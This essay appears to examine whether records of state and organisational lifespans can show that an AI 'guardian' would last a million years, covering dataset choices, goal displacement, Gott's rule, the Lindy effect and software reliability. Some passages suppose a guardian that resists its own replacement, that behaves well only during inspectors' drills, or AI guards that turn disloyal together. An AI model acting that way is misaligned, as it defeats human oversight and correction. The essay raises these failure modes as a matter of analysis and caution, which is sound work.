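In the MOROS dataset, Kemp counts three very different events as the end of a state: the collapse of a whole society, a change of political form, and a change of ruling elite, as when a warlord overthrew a Chinese dynasty. Kemp marks the dynastic changes so other researchers can exclude them. But the dates come from historians, who often don't define the end of a state. Kemp's most pressing plan for the dataset is to adopt a stricter definition, such as a prolonged loss of sovereignty.

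*The vulnerability of aging states*, which finds that states age, relies partly on MOROS and lists coups among the causes of states' demise. If many of the recorded endings are coups, the rising risk over the first two centuries may partly reflect how long a ruling family can stay in power rather than how long a state can last.

Ciliberti instead treats the Roman Empire as one long entry and the Byzantine Empire as another, regardless of how many dynasties ruled them. Each Chinese dynasty, however, has its own entry. Ciliberti concedes that such choices may look controversial but expects them not to matter much.

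The data come from economists who wanted to know which modern countries had once shared a ruler, so it hardly mattered to them if one ending appeared twice. *The Imperial Roots of Global Trade* (Gokmen, Vermeulen and Vézina, 2017) gives the dates for an earlier version of the data with 136 empires. It lists both a Roman Empire and a Western Roman Empire as ending in 476, and it lists the British Raj separately from the British Empire that contained it.

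With their dates, we can test different counting rules on Rome and China. The eight Chinese dynasties in the usual textbook sequence (Han, Jin, Sui, Tang, Song, Yuan, Ming and Qing) lasted 233 years on average, while Rome (800 BC to AD 476) and Byzantium (330 to 1453) averaged 1,199. Much of that difference comes from the convention of starting a new entry for each Chinese ruling family but not for each Roman one.

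| What counts as an ending | Entries | Mean lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Every ending on the list, plus Rome's change from republic to empire in 27 BC | 11 | 388 years |
| Every ending on the list | 10 | 426 years |
| Only a gap of more than 50 years before the next state in the sequence | 4 | 1,039 years |
| Only the fall of the last state in the sequence | 2 | 2,185 years |

Merging entries doesn't improve a guardian's estimated prospects much, though. A hazard of 1 in 2,185 a year is still more than 4,000 times too high for a 90% chance of lasting a million years. And if Ciliberti's dates are close to these, turning the ten entries into two would raise the dataset's average lifespan only from 298 years to about 314. Even if all 168 empires counted as a single state that ended once, after about 50,000 institution-years, the hazard would be about 190 times too high.

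Splitting one state into several entries can create patterns that aren't there. Gokmen and colleagues list one Bulgarian empire that lasted 337 years. Seshat splits it into two states, lasting 183 and 153 years, at about the time its ruler converted to Christianity. Seshat also splits the Chinese kingdom of Chu at 488 BC, the boundary between two conventional periods of Chinese history.

Historians tend to divide the past into periods of one or more centuries, and rarely into decades. Treating these periods as lifespans would show few early endings and many after a century or two, which would look like ageing. Kemp tried to avoid this by using Seshat entries only when they represented a distinct state.

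*Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (Washington State University, 2023) puts the limit on Chinese dynasties at about 300 years, but this supposed limit also depends on when one dynasty ends. Gokmen and colleagues treat the Han as one dynasty that lasted 425 years. The limit holds only if the Han counts as two dynasties, as it does for researchers who date a separate Eastern Han from AD 25.

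### Organisations that outlive their purpose

None of these rules depends on whether an institution was still doing what its founders wanted. Sociologists have studied that question mostly in clubs and charities. Sills, in *Voluntary Associations*, describes goal displacement, in which an organisation sets up procedures to reach its goal and its members gradually come to treat the procedures as the goal. Leaders who enjoy their position make this worse. A union official who would otherwise have to go back to the factory floor has a strong reason to put keeping the job ahead of the union's goals.

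Sills compares four American associations that had to adapt when the world changed around them:

- The Woman's Christian Temperance Union began by encouraging people, particularly poorer people, to give up alcohol. When drinking became respectable in the middle class, it turned to condemning the middle class.
- The Townsend Organization campaigned for a national pension during the Depression. Later it provided recreation for the elderly and kept itself going through retail sales.
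- The YMCA set out to improve the spiritual, mental and social condition of young men. It moved from evangelism towards sport and social activities.
- The Red Cross added public health work and a blood donor programme to its relief work in wars and disasters.

Sills classes the YMCA and the Red Cross as successes and the other two as failures, but the successes were mostly in membership, money and influence. The YMCA grew while doing less of the evangelism it had started with. All four changed their goals while still running, so a table of lifespans would have shown no endings. Since Sills chose them to illustrate adaptation, we can't use them to estimate how common such changes are.

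The charity now called the March of Dimes shows how this happens. President Franklin Roosevelt created it in 1938, as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, to fight polio. It funded Jonas Salk's vaccine, and in April 1955 researchers announced that the vaccine was safe and effective. The foundation had achieved its purpose in 17 years. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* recounts how Sills studied the foundation's volunteers for a 1957 book, when the foundation had not yet decided what to do with them.

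Baghdady and Maddock (2008), in *Marching to a Different Mission*, describe how the foundation's leaders chose a new cause. Its president, Basil O'Connor, had foreseen the problem in 1951 and recruited a colleague, Melvin Glasser, to be "in charge of worrying" about the future. Pollsters interviewed thousands of volunteers and members of the public, and Glasser drew up 28 criteria. One essential criterion was that the new health problem should threaten people of every class and region, which suited a charity that relied on small gifts from millions of donors. The leaders wanted a purpose that would fit the organisation they already had, and they rejected old age and mental illness partly because they doubted that local chapters would be interested or that volunteers would have enough to do.

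In 1958 O'Connor announced a programme that covered arthritis, birth defects and viral diseases as well as polio, but the public didn't support the change. Donations had peaked at more than $64 million in 1954 and fell for ten years. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent, and they owed hospitals about $7 million for the care of polio patients. O'Connor had promised to keep paying for that care, but ended the payments in 1960. So the charity survived partly by ending its help for the patients it had been set up to serve. It left arthritis to another charity in 1964, concentrated on birth defects and recovered. By 2008 its annual revenue was more than $244 million.

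How long this institution has lasted depends on what we count. The organisation is 88 years old and still operating, but its present name dates only from 2007. Its original purpose lasted about 20 years, until it was achieved.

In a history written for the March of Dimes, its archivist David Rose describes the charity's new mission in 1958 as birth defects, but doesn't mention arthritis or the end of payments for polio patients. Anyone judging whether an institution has kept its purpose therefore needs evidence from outside it.

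An organisation can also keep its purpose and carry it out badly for decades. Meyer and Zucker, in *Permanently Failing Organizations*, dispute the economists' view that efficient organisations constantly replace inefficient ones. They argue that performance and persistence have separate causes. An organisation can persist because people want it to continue for reasons of their own. A shipyard that loses money every year still provides jobs, and its town will fight to keep it open. *Organizational Extinction and Complex Systems* cites John Freeman and Michael Hannan's argument that some organisations sacrifice efficiency to build reserves, which help them survive changes that would destroy a leaner rival. A guardian would have large reserves and the whole world would depend on it, so it could probably go on failing for a long time before anyone shut it down.

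Political scientists have names for the ways a public institution can change its function without being abolished. Drift occurs when nobody updates a rule as circumstances change. If legislators leave a minimum wage law alone while prices double, the wage it guarantees buys half as much. In conversion, people redirect an institution to a new purpose, as when a government uses a tax database to find its critics. *Characterising institutional change* (2011) also describes layering, in which new elements added to an institution gradually alter its structure.

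In the introduction to *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Streeck and Thelen complain that other scholars tend to treat all such changes as minor adjustments that keep the existing system going. Lifespan data have the same flaw. Béland and Powell point out that these labels often describe a change without explaining it, so they don't help much in predicting how often such changes will happen.

Drift in this sense differs from goal drift because the institution's aims stay the same. A guardian with a mandate to watch laboratories for engineered viruses could keep that mandate unchanged for 10,000 years and still fail if the weapon it needed to detect wasn't a virus.

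### The failure that lifespan data miss

If a guardian stopped working, people would notice. If they were still alive, they could restart it, build another or go back to relying on governments. If its purpose changed, they might not notice, because it would still answer questions and might still occasionally catch a terrorist. It would also keep all its power, and it might treat any attempt to replace it as another threat to suppress.

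The delay before anyone notices a failure matters a lot. Suppose a guardian stops once in every 1,000 years of good service, and people repair it within a year. The world is then unprotected about 0.1% of the time. If the guardian instead changes its purpose at the same rate, and people take 50 years to notice and reverse the change, the world is unprotected nearly 5% of the time.

A guardian that changes its purpose isn't always worse than one that stops working. If it took up a harmless sideline, as the YMCA took up sport, it might still prevent plagues well, whereas a sudden stop could be disastrous in a world that had forgotten how to manage without a guardian.

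If a guardian has a yearly hazard *s* of stopping and a yearly hazard *c* of changing its purpose, the two add up, and the chance that it is still doing its job after *t* years is *e*^(−(*s*+*c*)*t*). Ciliberti's average of 298 years is at best an estimate of 1/*s*. If empires had lost their purpose at the same yearly rate as they ended, they would have served it for 149 years on average.

For the guardian to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, its total hazard over that time, from both kinds of failure combined, can be at most 0.105. If that is split evenly, the chance of each kind can be about 1 in 19 million a year. Backup copies might bring *s* close to zero without lowering *c*.

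Lifespan data also count some endings that weren't failures. The Sons of Liberty and the Committees of Correspondence, which opposed British rule in the American colonies, dissolved once they achieved their aims. Goertzel's AI Nanny would count as a death if it handed over power after 200 years as planned. When the Qing replaced the Ming in 1644, they kept much of the old bureaucracy and its examinations, so the state went on doing many of the same things under new rulers.

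Nobody has measured which error is larger. Empires are poor evidence about *c* in any case, because many had little purpose beyond ruling and so couldn't stray far from it. Charities and religious orders are more like a guardian in this respect, since their founders usually wrote down what they were for. A study of how long they kept to those aims would be more useful than another list of empires' lifespans.

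### A test that allows for adaptation

Healthy institutions also change what they do. Tim Lenton, one of the ageing study's researchers, told the University of Exeter that some societies lasted longer but "had to reinvent themselves". A guardian would have to adapt too, because one that started work in 1800 with a fixed list of dangers would have ignored nuclear weapons.

This reply is right about methods and lists of dangers, but almost any change looks like adaptation if the purpose is vague enough. The March of Dimes changed its purpose if that purpose was to defeat polio, but not if it was to protect children's health. "Protect humanity from catastrophe" is vaguer still, and a guardian that locked everyone in underground shelters could claim to be doing it.

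So people would have to write down, before the guardian started, what it should protect, whom it answers to and what it must never do. The guardian would count as surviving for as long as it could do that job and did it within those limits. Its name, hardware, software and methods could all change. Its purpose could change only if the people it protected agreed, through a procedure fixed at the start, while they still had the power to refuse. Any other change of purpose would count as the guardian's death, dated from when its behaviour changed, not when somebody noticed.

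The same test works for past institutions, with founding documents in place of the mandate. Kongo Gumi passes, because it still builds temples. The polio foundation finished its job in 1955 and then became a new charity with the same staff. Its leaders asked for the public's views, but four men worked out the new programme at a meeting in the Bahamas, and many volunteers later left.

Rome's change from republic to empire is harder to judge. The Roman state survived it if its purpose was to keep order and collect taxes, but not if its purpose was government by elected magistrates. In cases like this, a study should have two historians code the dates separately and should report the results under both readings.

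Someone would have to apply the test to a guardian while it was running. Inspectors could stage unannounced drills and compare its conduct with the original text, though a guardian far more intelligent than they are might recognise a drill and behave well until it was over. The inspectors would also be a human institution, as prone to goal displacement as any other. If each inspectorate lasted as long as an average empire, covering a million years would take about 3,400 of them in succession, and each would have to be as committed to the original text as the first.

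## How much can a few thousand years of data say about a million?

Even if historians found every missing state and agreed on when each one ended, their list would cover only about 5,000 years. An AI guardian might have to last a million years, which is 200 times as long. Statisticians have a simple way to work out the lowest hazard that a record of a given size can demonstrate. By that standard, recorded history is far too short to demonstrate a hazard low enough for a guardian to be likely to last a million years.

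### The rule of three

The best possible record has no failures. If the hazard is *h* a year, the chance of *n* institution-years without a failure is *e*^−*hn*, which equals 5% when *hn* is about 3 (−ln 0.05 = 2.996). So after *n* institution-years without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the hazard is below 3/*n*, because any higher hazard would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

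In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without cutting a bile duct by mistake can say only that the risk is probably below 1%.

A guardian needs a hazard of about 1 in 10 million a year. Demonstrating a hazard that low would take 30 million institution-years without a failure, equivalent to 6,000 states all lasting from the beginning of recorded history until today. If one of them had fallen, the requirement would rise to about 47 million institution-years.

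Ciliberti's 168 empires lasted about 50,000 years in total, and all of them fell. Even if none had fallen, the sample would be too small, because the upper limit on their annual risk of collapse would be 3/50,000, or about 1 in 17,000, which is still about 600 times too high for a guardian.

The rule only works if we choose what to watch before we know how it turned out. For a church that has lasted 2,000 years, it gives a maximum yearly hazard of 1 in 667, but this means little because we chose the church knowing it had survived. The figure is also an upper limit rather than an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in further calculations, in order to be cautious, can lead to errors. Anyone who took 1 in 667 as the church's actual hazard would give it a 10^−651 chance of lasting another million years, when the only evidence behind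 that figure is that the church has never failed.

### Watching many institutions for a short time

In principle, historians could follow 30,000 institutions for 1,000 years each instead of one institution for 30 million years. Light bulb makers similarly run thousands of bulbs for a few weeks instead of one bulb for a century. The two kinds of test are equivalent only if the risk of failure doesn't depend on age.

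Human lifespans show how extrapolation can go wrong. Suppose researchers follow a million ten-year-olds for a year and 100 of them die. The hazard is 1 in 10,000 per year, and if it stayed that low for life, people would live for 10,000 years on average. *Human mortality at extreme age* (2020) estimates that people over 108 have about a 50% chance of surviving another year. Following a billion ten-year-olds would make the estimate for ten-year-olds more precise, but it wouldn't show the risk of death at 108.

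Only five of Ciliberti's empires lasted more than 1,000 years. Rome, Byzantium and Venice lasted just over a millennium, while Elam and the Pandyan dynasty of south India lasted about two. Together, the five provide roughly 2,500 institution-years beyond the age of 1,000, or one ending every 500 institution-years. With only five endings, the true annual hazard at those ages could easily be anywhere from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,500, so it may have risen, fallen or stayed at 1 in 298.

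There is slight evidence that the hazard fell as empires aged. If all 168 empires had a constant hazard of 1 in 298 a year, the chance of two or more lasting 2,000 years would be only about 2%. But MOROS leaves out Elam as too uncertain, and without Elam this evidence mostly disappears. The sample has no data beyond about 2,000 years.

### The same past, different futures

Suppose an institution is 2,000 years old and has faced a hazard of 1 in 298 for its whole life. The table shows four assumptions about what happens next. A record that stops at age 2,000 fits all four equally well, because they differ only after that age.

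| Hazard after age 2,000 | Chance of lasting another century | Chance of lasting another million years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 in 298 | 71.5% | 10^−1457 |
| Falls in inverse proportion to the square root of age | 71.8% | 10^−125 |
| Falls in inverse proportion to age | 72.1% | 10^−18 |
| Drops to 1 in 2,000, then falls in inverse proportion to age | 95.2% | 0.2% |

Another century of observation would hardly help historians tell the first three assumptions apart. To have a good chance of distinguishing 71.5% from 72.1%, they would need to follow tens of thousands of institutions that were already 2,000 years old. Over a million years, however, the predictions from those two assumptions differ by a factor of more than 10^1400.

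So the figure of 10^−1457 comes almost entirely from an assumption about ages that nobody has observed. The same is true of the 0.2%, but a well-known argument supports that figure.

### Gott's rule

In 1969 the astrophysicist Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so it had a 50% chance of falling in the middle half of the Wall's life. At the start of that middle half, the Wall's remaining life would be three times its current age, and at the end it would be a third of its current age. As Gott recalled in *New Scientist*, he told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

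Gott later switched to 95% limits, which put the remaining lifespan between 1/39 of the present age and 39 times it. The chance that something will last at least another *Y* times its present age is 1/(1 + *Y*). For a 2,000-year-old institution to last another million years, *Y* is 500, so the chance is 1 in 501, or about 0.2%.

Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports several tests of the rule. One covered the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day his first paper on the rule appeared in 1993. The 95% limits were right for 295 of them and wrong for 17, with one case undecided. He also tracked the 44 plays and musicals then running on and off Broadway. According to Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, 42 had closed by 2016, all within the limits.

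These limits are very wide. A play that has been running for a year should run for between nine more days and 39 more years. The tests also provide little evidence about extreme survival, which is what matters for a guardian. If the rule is right, about 1 in 501 things last at least another 500 times their present age, so we should expect fewer than one among 313 leaders. A rule that worked perfectly up to 39 times the present age and failed completely after that would have done just as well in the tests.

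The physicist Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, raises a more basic objection. If we pick something at random without knowing its age, there is a 50% chance that it is in the first half of its life. Once we know its age, that chance depends on how long such things usually last. About half the crowd at a baseball game may be in the first half of their lives, but a 60-year-old in the crowd doesn't have a 50% chance of reaching 120.

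In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs that belonged to people in his department. For each of the six that were over ten, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog wouldn't live to twice its age. Under Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of living that long, and Caves offered him two-to-one odds. Gott declined. All six dogs had died by 2008, and Caves would have won every bet.

Gott replies that the rule applies to a random dog, or to all 24 together, but not to the oldest ones, which are "special by definition". This is a reasonable defence, but it also rules out using the rule for the Catholic Church, which comes up in this debate because it is so old. (Gott has nevertheless applied it to Christianity, Stonehenge and Oxford University.)

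He also refuses to use the rule at weddings, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. People deciding whether to build a guardian would be in the same position. A guardian that hasn't started yet has an age of zero, so the rule has no age to multiply. After ten years of service, its chance of lasting another million years would be 1 in 100,001 under the rule.

### Starting from ignorance

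Gott also derives his rule by assuming complete ignorance about how long something will last. He first treats a lifespan of 10 to 100 years as just as likely as one of 100 to 1,000 years, or of 1 million to 10 million. He then weights each possible lifespan *T* by 1/*T*, because the longer something lasts, the smaller the chance of finding it at any particular age.

Caves objects that long-lived things are more likely to be around for us to find, which cancels the second step. Gott accepts this for people who start with real data on lifespans, but not for people who start with none. The dispute matters less for states, since we have data on hundreds of them. Ord points out that the argument depends on "knowing exactly nothing", and that any further information about similar things generally changes the answer.

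The data on empires don't fit Gott's rule very well. If Ciliberti's constant hazard is right, about 120 of his 168 empires reached the age of 100. The rule predicts that 12 of those would reach 1,000, but only five did.

Gott agrees that data can improve on his rule. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, the rule predicted that he would stay in office for between 3 and 4,953 more days. The record of earlier presidents narrowed that range to between 72 and 4,295 days, and adding the constitutional limit on terms narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton stayed in office for another 2,795 days.

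Caves thinks most human institutions have easily identified timescales, such as the length of a presidential term. In an earlier paper, also called *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, he suggests that an established journal such as *Nature* might face a constant hazard of 1 in 60 a year, based on roughly a human lifetime. *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, so Gott's rule gave it a 50% chance of lasting another 123 years. With a constant hazard of 1 in 60, the chance would be 13%. Caves also describes hazards between these two, which fall with age but more slowly than Gott's rule requires.

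### The Lindy effect

Gott's rule is a version of the Lindy effect, in which the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to keep lasting. The writer Nassim Taleb's standard example is a book that has been in print for 40 years and can therefore be expected to stay in print for another 40.

Ord shows that several versions of this idea contradict one another. They give very different chances of another million years to an institution that is already 2,000 years old:

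- If the *median* time remaining always equals the present age, survival falls in inverse proportion to age. This is Gott's rule, and the chance is 1 in 501.
- If the *average* time remaining always equals the present age, survival falls with the square of age, and the chance is about 1 in 251,000.
- If the institution's strength drifts up and down at random and it ends when that strength runs out, survival falls with the square root of age. The chance is about 1 in 22.

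The last of these is essentially the charitable foundation that is equally likely to gain or lose $1 million each year. It produces the strongest Lindy effect of the three, with a median time remaining of three times the present age.

Taleb explains the effect by saying that some things get stronger under stress. Ord shows that it can appear even if nothing gets stronger and every institution has a constant hazard, as long as we don't know what that hazard is, because long survival is evidence that an institution was sturdy all along.

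That explanation requires that the hazard can be arbitrarily close to zero, which matters a great deal over a million years. If the hazard can't fall below some minimum, the Lindy effect fades with age and survival eventually declines exponentially again. Suppose every institution faces an inescapable danger that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending it each year. Adding this danger to Gott's rule would reduce a 2,000-year-old institution's chance of lasting another million years from 1 in 501 to about 1 in 11 million. But the danger would have had only a 2% chance of striking in the institution's first 2,000 years, so we could easily not know about it.

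The effect also disappears if the hazard grows exponentially with age, as it does for most of a human life. This could matter for states if Roman and colleagues are right that empires decline because their administrative costs grow exponentially.

Ord advises caution about using the Lindy effect for extreme cases or very old things, since it may hold only over a limited range of ages. A 2,000-year-old institution lasting another million years is an extreme case by any of these formulas. The 0.2% is useful mainly for showing that the data allow a number vastly larger than 10^−1457, and I wouldn't use it as an estimate.

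### Why testing can't prove that software is safe enough

Engineers ran into the same problem when they began letting computers fly aircraft. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system that must have no more than a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, its average time to failure would be 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, and a tester with one copy should expect to wait that long to see it fail. With 10,000 copies the wait would be 114 years, but testers can rarely afford more than ten. If the failure rate changed over time, they would have to measure it separately at each age.

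Fixing faults along the way doesn't shorten the test enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its programmers removed the first bug, and on 0.08% after they removed the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to be safe enough for the mission. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

The faults that cause trouble most often show up first, so those that remain rarely cause trouble. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A guardian with a fault like that could work perfectly for as long as all of recorded history before anyone saw it go wrong.

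Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a period of perfect operation tells us about the future. They assumed that a program has a constant failure rate and that, before testing, every possible rate is equally likely. After the program has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, its chance of running for a further time *t* is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

This is Gott's rule again, but derived without his assumption that we are observing at a random moment. By this formula, a guardian would have to run for 9 million years without a failure to have a 90% chance of lasting another million. Under the rule of three, it would have to run for 30 million years, because that rule requires 95% confidence that the hazard is low enough to give that 90% chance.

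The answer also depends on how we represent our ignorance of the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that one common method doesn't work when no failures have been observed, and they call the assumption they used instead "rather unrealistic". Another standard choice, which gives more weight to low failure rates, replaces their formula with its square root. A 2,000-year-old institution would then have a 4.5% chance of lasting another million years, instead of 0.2%.

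Engineers usually know something before testing starts, such as how well their methods worked on earlier projects, but this helps less than one might hope. Suppose a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, and its engineers conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for a million more. In two examples that Littlewood and Strigini work out, the engineers would already have put the chance at about 46% or 50% before the test. Even if ten earlier guardians had all met the required standard, a simple formula in their paper would give the next one only an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it.

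Software can run much faster than real time, which would shorten the tests. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could check it to the required standard in about 16 months. Similarly, 10,000 copies of a guardian running at 1,000 times normal speed would complete 30 million simulated years in three years. But the simulated dangers would have to resemble the real ones, and nobody knows what a guardian would face in its 400,000th year. No copy would have run for more than 3,000 simulated years either, so the test would again depend on the hazard not changing with age.

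Regulators largely accept that testing has this limit. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes avionics guidance that does not endorse methods for predicting software reliability because their results don't justify confidence. It also notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, says very high reliability is hard to demonstrate by testing. In the early 1990s, British nuclear guidelines didn't allow anyone to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed to be safer had to have separate safety systems too. The equivalent for a guardian would be to keep other protections against catastrophe, so that humanity's survival never depended on the guardian alone.

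### What the record can rule out

A few thousand years of data are enough to show that ordinary states don't have a hazard as low as a guardian needs. If they did, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 50,000 institution-years would be 0.5%, and the chance of seeing 168 would be about 10^−689. If the hazard is constant, the 95% confidence interval from Ciliberti's sample is about 1 in 349 to 1 in 256 a year. Biases in the sample could widen that range, but not by a factor of tens of thousands.

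Even the version of the Lindy effect most generous to old institutions gives a 2,000-year-old institution only a 4.5% chance of lasting another million years, far short of 90%. The Church's survival so far therefore doesn't justify expecting a guardian to last a million years.

The historical record can't show that a guardian would fail at the same rate as an empire, because it includes no guardians. Even if a guardian's yearly risk of failure were constant, it would have to serve for about 900 years without failing before we could be 95% confident that it was safer than an average empire. To be equally confident that it had at least a 90% chance of completing the AI Nanny's 200-year term, we would need to see about 5,700 years without a failure.

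## Do past dangers predict future ones?

If a guardian ran for 5,700 years without failing, we would know it could handle the dangers of those years, but not whether it could handle others. A hazard is non-stationary if it changes with the calendar date and not only with the age of the thing at risk. For example, any house in London was more likely to burn down in 1940 than in 1930, regardless of its age.

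Old records can easily give no warning that risks will change. According to *Survival and longevity of European rulers*, monarchs in western Europe survived about as well as those in southern Europe between 1500 and 1749. After 1750, western monarchs' risk of death was less than half that of southern monarchs. Someone forecasting in 1749 from the previous 250 years of data would not have predicted this difference.

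### Age, era and founding date

A state that forms in 1400 and falls in 1600 lasts 200 years. It may have fallen because it weakened with age, because the years around 1600 were dangerous for every state, or because states that began around 1400 had poor institutions. Historians can't compare states that differ only in age, only in founding date or only in the date they fell, because any two of these determine the third.

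Demographers call this the age-period-cohort problem, and collecting more data doesn't solve it. Suppose each state's hazard rises by 1% for every year of its age, and nothing else affects it. The same records would fit a world in which states don't age, hazards rise by 1% every calendar year, and each state's hazard is 1% lower for every year later it was founded. Both accounts give the same forecast if every trend continues. But they have different implications for an AI guardian, because restoring itself from a backup might let it escape ageing but wouldn't make the world less dangerous.

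Only straight-line trends are ambiguous in this way. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) shows that the slopes for age, era and founding date can offset one another completely. *Using smoothing splines to resolve the curvature identifiability problem in age-period-cohort models* (2021) explains that bends in each trend can still be identified. *The vulnerability of aging states*, by Scheffer and colleagues, reports such a bend, with risk rising for two centuries and then leveling off. In principle, the risk from age could instead stay level for two centuries and then fall, with straight-line trends in era and founding date offsetting the difference.

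That alternative is hard to believe. If the hazard triples over a state's first two centuries and ageing isn't the cause, the world's dangers would have to triple every two centuries. Between 2000 BC and AD 1800 they would have grown more than a billionfold, while new states became sturdier at exactly the same rate. A steady trend in danger of any plausible size would barely change the estimate of ageing. Missing short-lived states are a much more serious problem for that estimate.

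Sudden crises are harder to dismiss. Scheffer and colleagues plot each state's lifespan against the year it formed, once for MOROS and once for Seshat, and add averages for windows that each contain 1% of the data. If the states that formed shortly before 1200 BC had short lives, the plots wouldn't show whether they were badly organised or ran into the collapse of the Bronze Age states, which Kemp dates to around 1177 BC.

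Each window also holds only about three states. If lifespans follow an exponential distribution, the average of three typically differs from the true mean by more than half, so a few low points could be due to chance. The way a study selects states can also make the most recently founded ones look short-lived. If it includes only states that had ended by 1800, a state that formed in 1700 can appear only if it lasted less than a century.

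A shared crisis also makes the record less informative than it looks, because ten states that fall in the same collapse are not ten independent tests of how long a state can last.

Scheffer doesn't think we can simply assume the old rates still hold. In Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), he says that modern technology and international economic cooperation may make states more stable. But he told the University of Exeter that we can't expect modern societies to be immune to the mechanisms that brought down earlier ones. Resilience says that states now depend on one another so much that trouble in one could spread to many. So even for ordinary states, it isn't clear whether the hazard has gone up or down.

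### Four old causes of collapse

A better approach is to ask what brought down past governments and whether it could bring down a guardian. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technological change, and internal rebellion as causes. They don't claim the list is complete, but they use it to argue that the historical record is weak evidence against a guardian lasting.

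Foreign intervention is the simplest case. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because other countries defeated it, and a world government would have no other countries to defeat it. In the simulation from *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, neighbours annex 70% of states. If the same share of Ciliberti's empires fell to neighbours, removing conquest would cut their hazard from 1 in 298 a year to about 1 in 1,000. This is still more than 9,000 times too high for a guardian that has to last a million years.

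Even that is generous, because a state that nobody conquers may soon fall for another reason. In the simulation, small isolated states that start with low populations all run out of elite positions and collapse after about 500 years. Tim Kohler, one of the ageing study's researchers, says of real states in Washington State University's announcement that droughts and other outside shocks are often only triggers, and that a society's internal condition determines whether they have any effect. If that is also true of invasions, removing them would leave a society's internal weakness in place.

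A guardian also wouldn't die of old age, which matters if regimes change course mainly when their leaders die. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Roman history supports Sandberg. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* cites a count in which 43 of 69 emperors died by murder, suicide or in battle.

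Assassination would also be little threat to a guardian with spare copies. But it would still have successors if it replaced its own software with better versions. One replacement a year would mean a million successions in a million years. For a 90% chance that they all went well, each could have at most about a 1 in 9.5 million chance of putting the wrong system in charge, even if nothing else could go wrong.

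New technology has often changed what societies value and who holds power. Finnveden and colleagues' examples include farming, which favoured hierarchies, and the printing press, which helped Protestantism spread. They expect technology to stop causing such changes once a society has invented everything important. Even before then, a sufficiently dominant institution could keep any new technology from helping its opponents, or could halt research altogether. But no society has ever run out of things to invent, so we have no record of how long that takes or how stable such a society would be.

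Japan's history provides some evidence about halting a technology. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Finnveden and colleagues use this as an example of foreign influence. It suggests that a ban can last when nobody outside can break it, but it also shows that a ban can leave a country badly prepared for anyone who hasn't followed it. A guardian would have to enforce its ban everywhere, including in laboratories it didn't know about.

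The remaining cause is rebellion, which may be the most relevant because all the largest empires in the simulation collapse from within. Finnveden and colleagues divide rebellions into two kinds. In the first, soldiers or officials turn against the government or stand aside while others do. Replacing them with loyal AI systems would prevent this. In the second, the population defeats government forces that stay loyal, which couldn't happen if those forces were strong enough.

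The first argument works only if the AI systems are loyal and stay loyal. AI palace guards would have no families to protect or wages to complain about, but if training gave them the wrong goal, they might all become disloyal at once. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about alignment and stable goals than about storing information or holding off outsiders. Automation would replace the danger of mutiny with the danger of faulty alignment, and we have no long record of how often alignment fails.

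Nobody can yet say how much of the historical hazard came from each cause, because MOROS doesn't record why states ended. But removing these four causes would reduce an empire's hazard to the level a guardian needs only if they accounted for all but about 1 in 32,000 endings. Even if historians traced the ends of all 168 of Ciliberti's empires to these four causes, by the rule of three other causes could account for up to 1.8% of endings, or about 1 in 56.

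Finnveden and colleagues are right that an empire's hazard is a poor estimate of a guardian's, but their argument doesn't give us an estimate to replace it.

### Dangers with no record

A guardian would also face dangers that never threatened an empire. For example, a software flaw shared by every copy could disable it everywhere on the same day. Finnveden and colleagues say that cybersecurity is their main source of uncertainty about whether anyone could destroy a dominant institution. They suggest that some hacks might cause worldwide damage only because power was so centralised.

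A guardian also faces dangers both from changing and from staying the same. If it modifies itself, it could introduce a mistake, and learning about the world might shift its goals. If it never changes, a rival AI might overtake it. Finnveden and colleagues concede that an aligned AI may struggle to supervise a much more capable one, because it may not understand what the more capable AI is doing. They suggest that the institution might have to ensure that no other AI surpasses its own, possibly by banning anything better. The guardian would then have to either improve itself safely or rely on a ban that held for a million years.

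Aliens with greater military power could end even a guardian that had no rivals on Earth. Finnveden and colleagues cite models in which we probably won't see another civilization for billions of years. If the average wait were 1 billion years, the chance of contact within a million years would be about 0.1%. This danger matters much less than the other new ones, unless the guardian is meant to last as long as the Sun.

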